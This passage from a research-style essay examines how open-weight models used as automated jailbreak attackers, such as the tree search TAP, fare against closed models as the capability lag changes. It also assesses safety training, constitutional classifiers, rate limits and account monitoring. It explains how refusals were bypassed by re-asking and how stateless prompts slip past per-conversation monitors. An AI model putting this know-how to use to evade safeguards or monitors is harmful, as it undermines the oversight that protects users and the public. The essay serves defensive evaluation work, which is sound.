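The estimates don't show the lag shrinking steadily. AISI found that it had narrowed since 2025, but Barry's estimate for a newer model is at the upper end of AISI's range, and Epoch's general estimate rose slightly. The tests differ too much to form a single series. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips and closed-model companies are making it harder to train on their models' output.

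All these figures also describe the best open-weight models, which can be too large for a home computer. Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, has 1.1 trillion parameters and would take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Someone with only one graphics card is further behind the frontier than the table suggests.

### Why months don't measure the capability gap

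By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grew because no better open-weight model was released in those 29 days.

The faster the best closed models improve, the more benchmark points a given lag represents. A four-month lag amounts to 4 points if those models gain 1 point a month, but 8 if they gain 2. Open-weight models could therefore stay four months behind while the gap in ability doubles. On Epoch's index, the average gap was about 7 points in the 2025 analysis and 8 in early 2026. The later figure has a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, so the gap may not have changed. Edwards and Emberson think their estimate may understate the true gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

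The size of the gap also depends on the index. On the index that Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which is 8% lower. On Artificial Analysis's other main index, Tom's Hardware reports scores of 65 and 47 for the same models, so Kimi's was 28% lower. Neither pair of scores can be used with Panfilov and colleagues' curve, which requires MMLU-Pro scores. The published lags therefore can't be used to estimate how often the best open-weight attacker would break the newest target, or whether that rate is rising.

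Another problem is that the cybersecurity estimates measure skill at hacking, not at writing jailbreaks. They are more useful for judging what an attacker would gain by jailbreaking a closed model. If an open-weight model is just as good at hacking, an attacker who wants help with hacking doesn't need to jailbreak a closed one. If the lag between open-weight and closed models shrinks, closed models would therefore become easier to jailbreak, but attackers would gain less by doing so.

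Closed models are still better at the hardest hacking tasks. The Decoder reports that AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. It was far behind the leading US models at turning them into working attacks, although its safeguards didn't block the attempt.

The advantage may not last long. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Claude Mythos Preview, only five months earlier. Anthropic, where the authors work, competes with GLM-5.3's developer and argues for restricted access to such models, so it has an interest in the conclusion. CAISI also tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability and ranked it first among open-weight models.

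### Defences that a better attacker can defeat

Of the main defences, safety training is the one whose effectiveness depends most on the attacker's skill, because the target itself has to recognise a harmful request and a better attacker is better at disguising one. Weak training takes hardly any skill to bypass. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

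A classifier that reads only prompts has much the same weakness as safety training, because a skilled attacker can hide the purpose of a request. An output classifier should depend less on the attacker's skill, because it can look for a complete set of instructions in the answer, however clever the prompt. To evade it, the attacker would also have to get the target to disguise the answer. An output classifier helps only if it is good, and Llama Guard lowered TAP's success rate on GPT-4 only slightly.

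Anthropic trains its more elaborate classifiers from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a version for dangerous chemistry that withstood a varied collection of jailbreaks kept out of its training, including some designed specifically to get around classifiers. It increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals.

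*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that uses less computation than the 2025 version. In the first stage, a linear probe, which is a simple calculation on the numbers inside the target model, monitors every exchange while the model is writing. The second stage is a classifier that takes more computation, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Running it only when the probe flags an exchange saves most of the computation. The paper gives the system's overhead as 3.5% relative to the previous generation. If that means 3.5% of the 2025 system's overhead, the new one adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests, or one in 2,000.

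Testers found no universal jailbreak that made this system answer all eight of their target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. A prompt that got a full answer to only one question would not meet this standard, but that is the kind of prompt tree search looks for. The 2025 test also used a set of jailbreaks fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers work against an attacker model that can read each refusal and try again.

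Franco's study comes closer to such a test, since classifiers probably blocked many of his searches on Fable 5, but he couldn't switch them off to measure their effect. Testing increasingly able attackers against one model, with and without its classifiers, would show how much less attacker skill helps against classifiers than against safety training.

Rate limits, which cap how many prompts an account can send, work against any attacker but hurt weak ones more, because weak attackers make up for low ability mainly by sending more prompts. Suppose again that one attacker's prompts each have a 2% chance of working and another's have a 0.2% chance. Under a strict limit of 20 prompts, the first attacker succeeds 33% of the time and the second 4%.

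Account monitoring has a similar effect, because every failed attempt is a chance to get caught. Suppose each prompt succeeds with probability p, triggers a warning with probability q and otherwise has no effect, and that the company closes the account after the third warning. The chance of success before then is

1 − (q / (p + q))³.

If q is 10%, the stronger attacker succeeds 42% of the time and the weaker one 6%. But with ten accounts, the weaker attacker would succeed about 45% of the time. How well this defence works therefore depends partly on how hard it is to open another account, which does not depend on the attacker model.

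Monitoring a tree search also means connecting separate conversations. Li and colleagues distinguish monitors that check one message, one conversation or several conversations together, and they argue that attacks with several branches can require the last kind. TAP sends each prompt without any history, so each conversation contains only a single odd request. A monitor that checks the whole account would have dozens of versions of that request, sent within minutes, to compare.

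Open-weight models lose these outer defences once people download them, but the defences are already in commercial use on closed models. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard consists entirely of safeguards that leading developers already run, so the developers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wouldn't have to invent anything to meet it.

### What to report and when to test again

Evaluators should state the attacker, the judge and the query budget with every success rate. A statement that TAP breaks Fable 5 for 5% of requests leaves out that the attacker was Qwen3-32B, that it could send at most 24 prompts and that four of five judges had to agree. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the rate reflects a strong defence or a weak attack. Evaluators should also give the test date and list the active classifiers, since a company can change its classifiers without renaming the model.

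A success rate also becomes outdated as attackers improve, even if the target stays the same. The best time to repeat a test is when a clearly stronger open-weight model appears. Evaluators should then run both the old attacker and the new one with the same judge, budget and requests. If both beat the earlier success rate, the target or its classifiers have probably changed. If only the new attacker does, its ability is the likely reason. This comparison needs many requests, because with 50, a rise from 5% to 8% would mean only one or two more successes.

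A company with an unreleased frontier model can remove that model's refusals and use it to attack the models it has already deployed, without waiting for open-weight models to catch up. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, the result gives a rough idea of what outsiders will be able to do in four to seven months. This estimate could be too optimistic, because a small model trained specifically to write jailbreaks might reach that level sooner.

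Testing new models as attackers matters even more when the developer plans to release the weights, because the release affects the security of every other company's models and the developer can't take it back. These tests should use a version without refusals, because users will make one. They should include a search program as well as free conversation. Qwen3 235B did badly at running a whole conversation, so a developer who tested only that might have concluded it was no threat. If a new model turns out to be a much better attacker than existing ones, its developer could warn other companies before publishing the weights, so they have time to strengthen their classifiers.

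### How much harm a benchmark success adds

A serious objection to all these success rates is that many of the answers are harmless in practice. A search engine can supply some of them, and anyone running an unrestricted open-weight attacker can make the harmful request to that model directly and may get an equally good answer.

The most important score in the Frontier Model Forum's framework is how much more a jailbreak gives an attacker than existing tools do, and this score limits all the others. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic. Black-market services already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless it produces a better one.

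The objection holds for many benchmark requests, and it is a good reason not to read a 9% success rate as a 9% chance of disaster. But an attacker can use the same search program for any request, including the few for which a frontier model can provide information that other tools can't. The results on Chrome vulnerabilities suggest that such requests exist. Success on easy requests doesn't guarantee success on these, because developers concentrate their classifiers on the most dangerous subjects. Evaluators therefore need to test the dangerous requests separately instead of inferring the risk from an average.

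The harm behind a given success rate also changes over time. As open-weight models improve, an answer from an old target adds less to what people can already get, but a new target may know more, so jailbreaking it would add more.

Evaluators could measure the added harm of a jailbreak by first putting each request directly to the attacker model, which will answer as well as it can if it has no refusals. They would then count a jailbreak of Fable 5 by Qwen3-32B, for example, only if Fable 5's answer was more accurate or more useful than Qwen3-32B's. This requires judges who can tell correct instructions from ones that only sound plausible, which is expensive for subjects like chemistry, where the judges would have to be experts.
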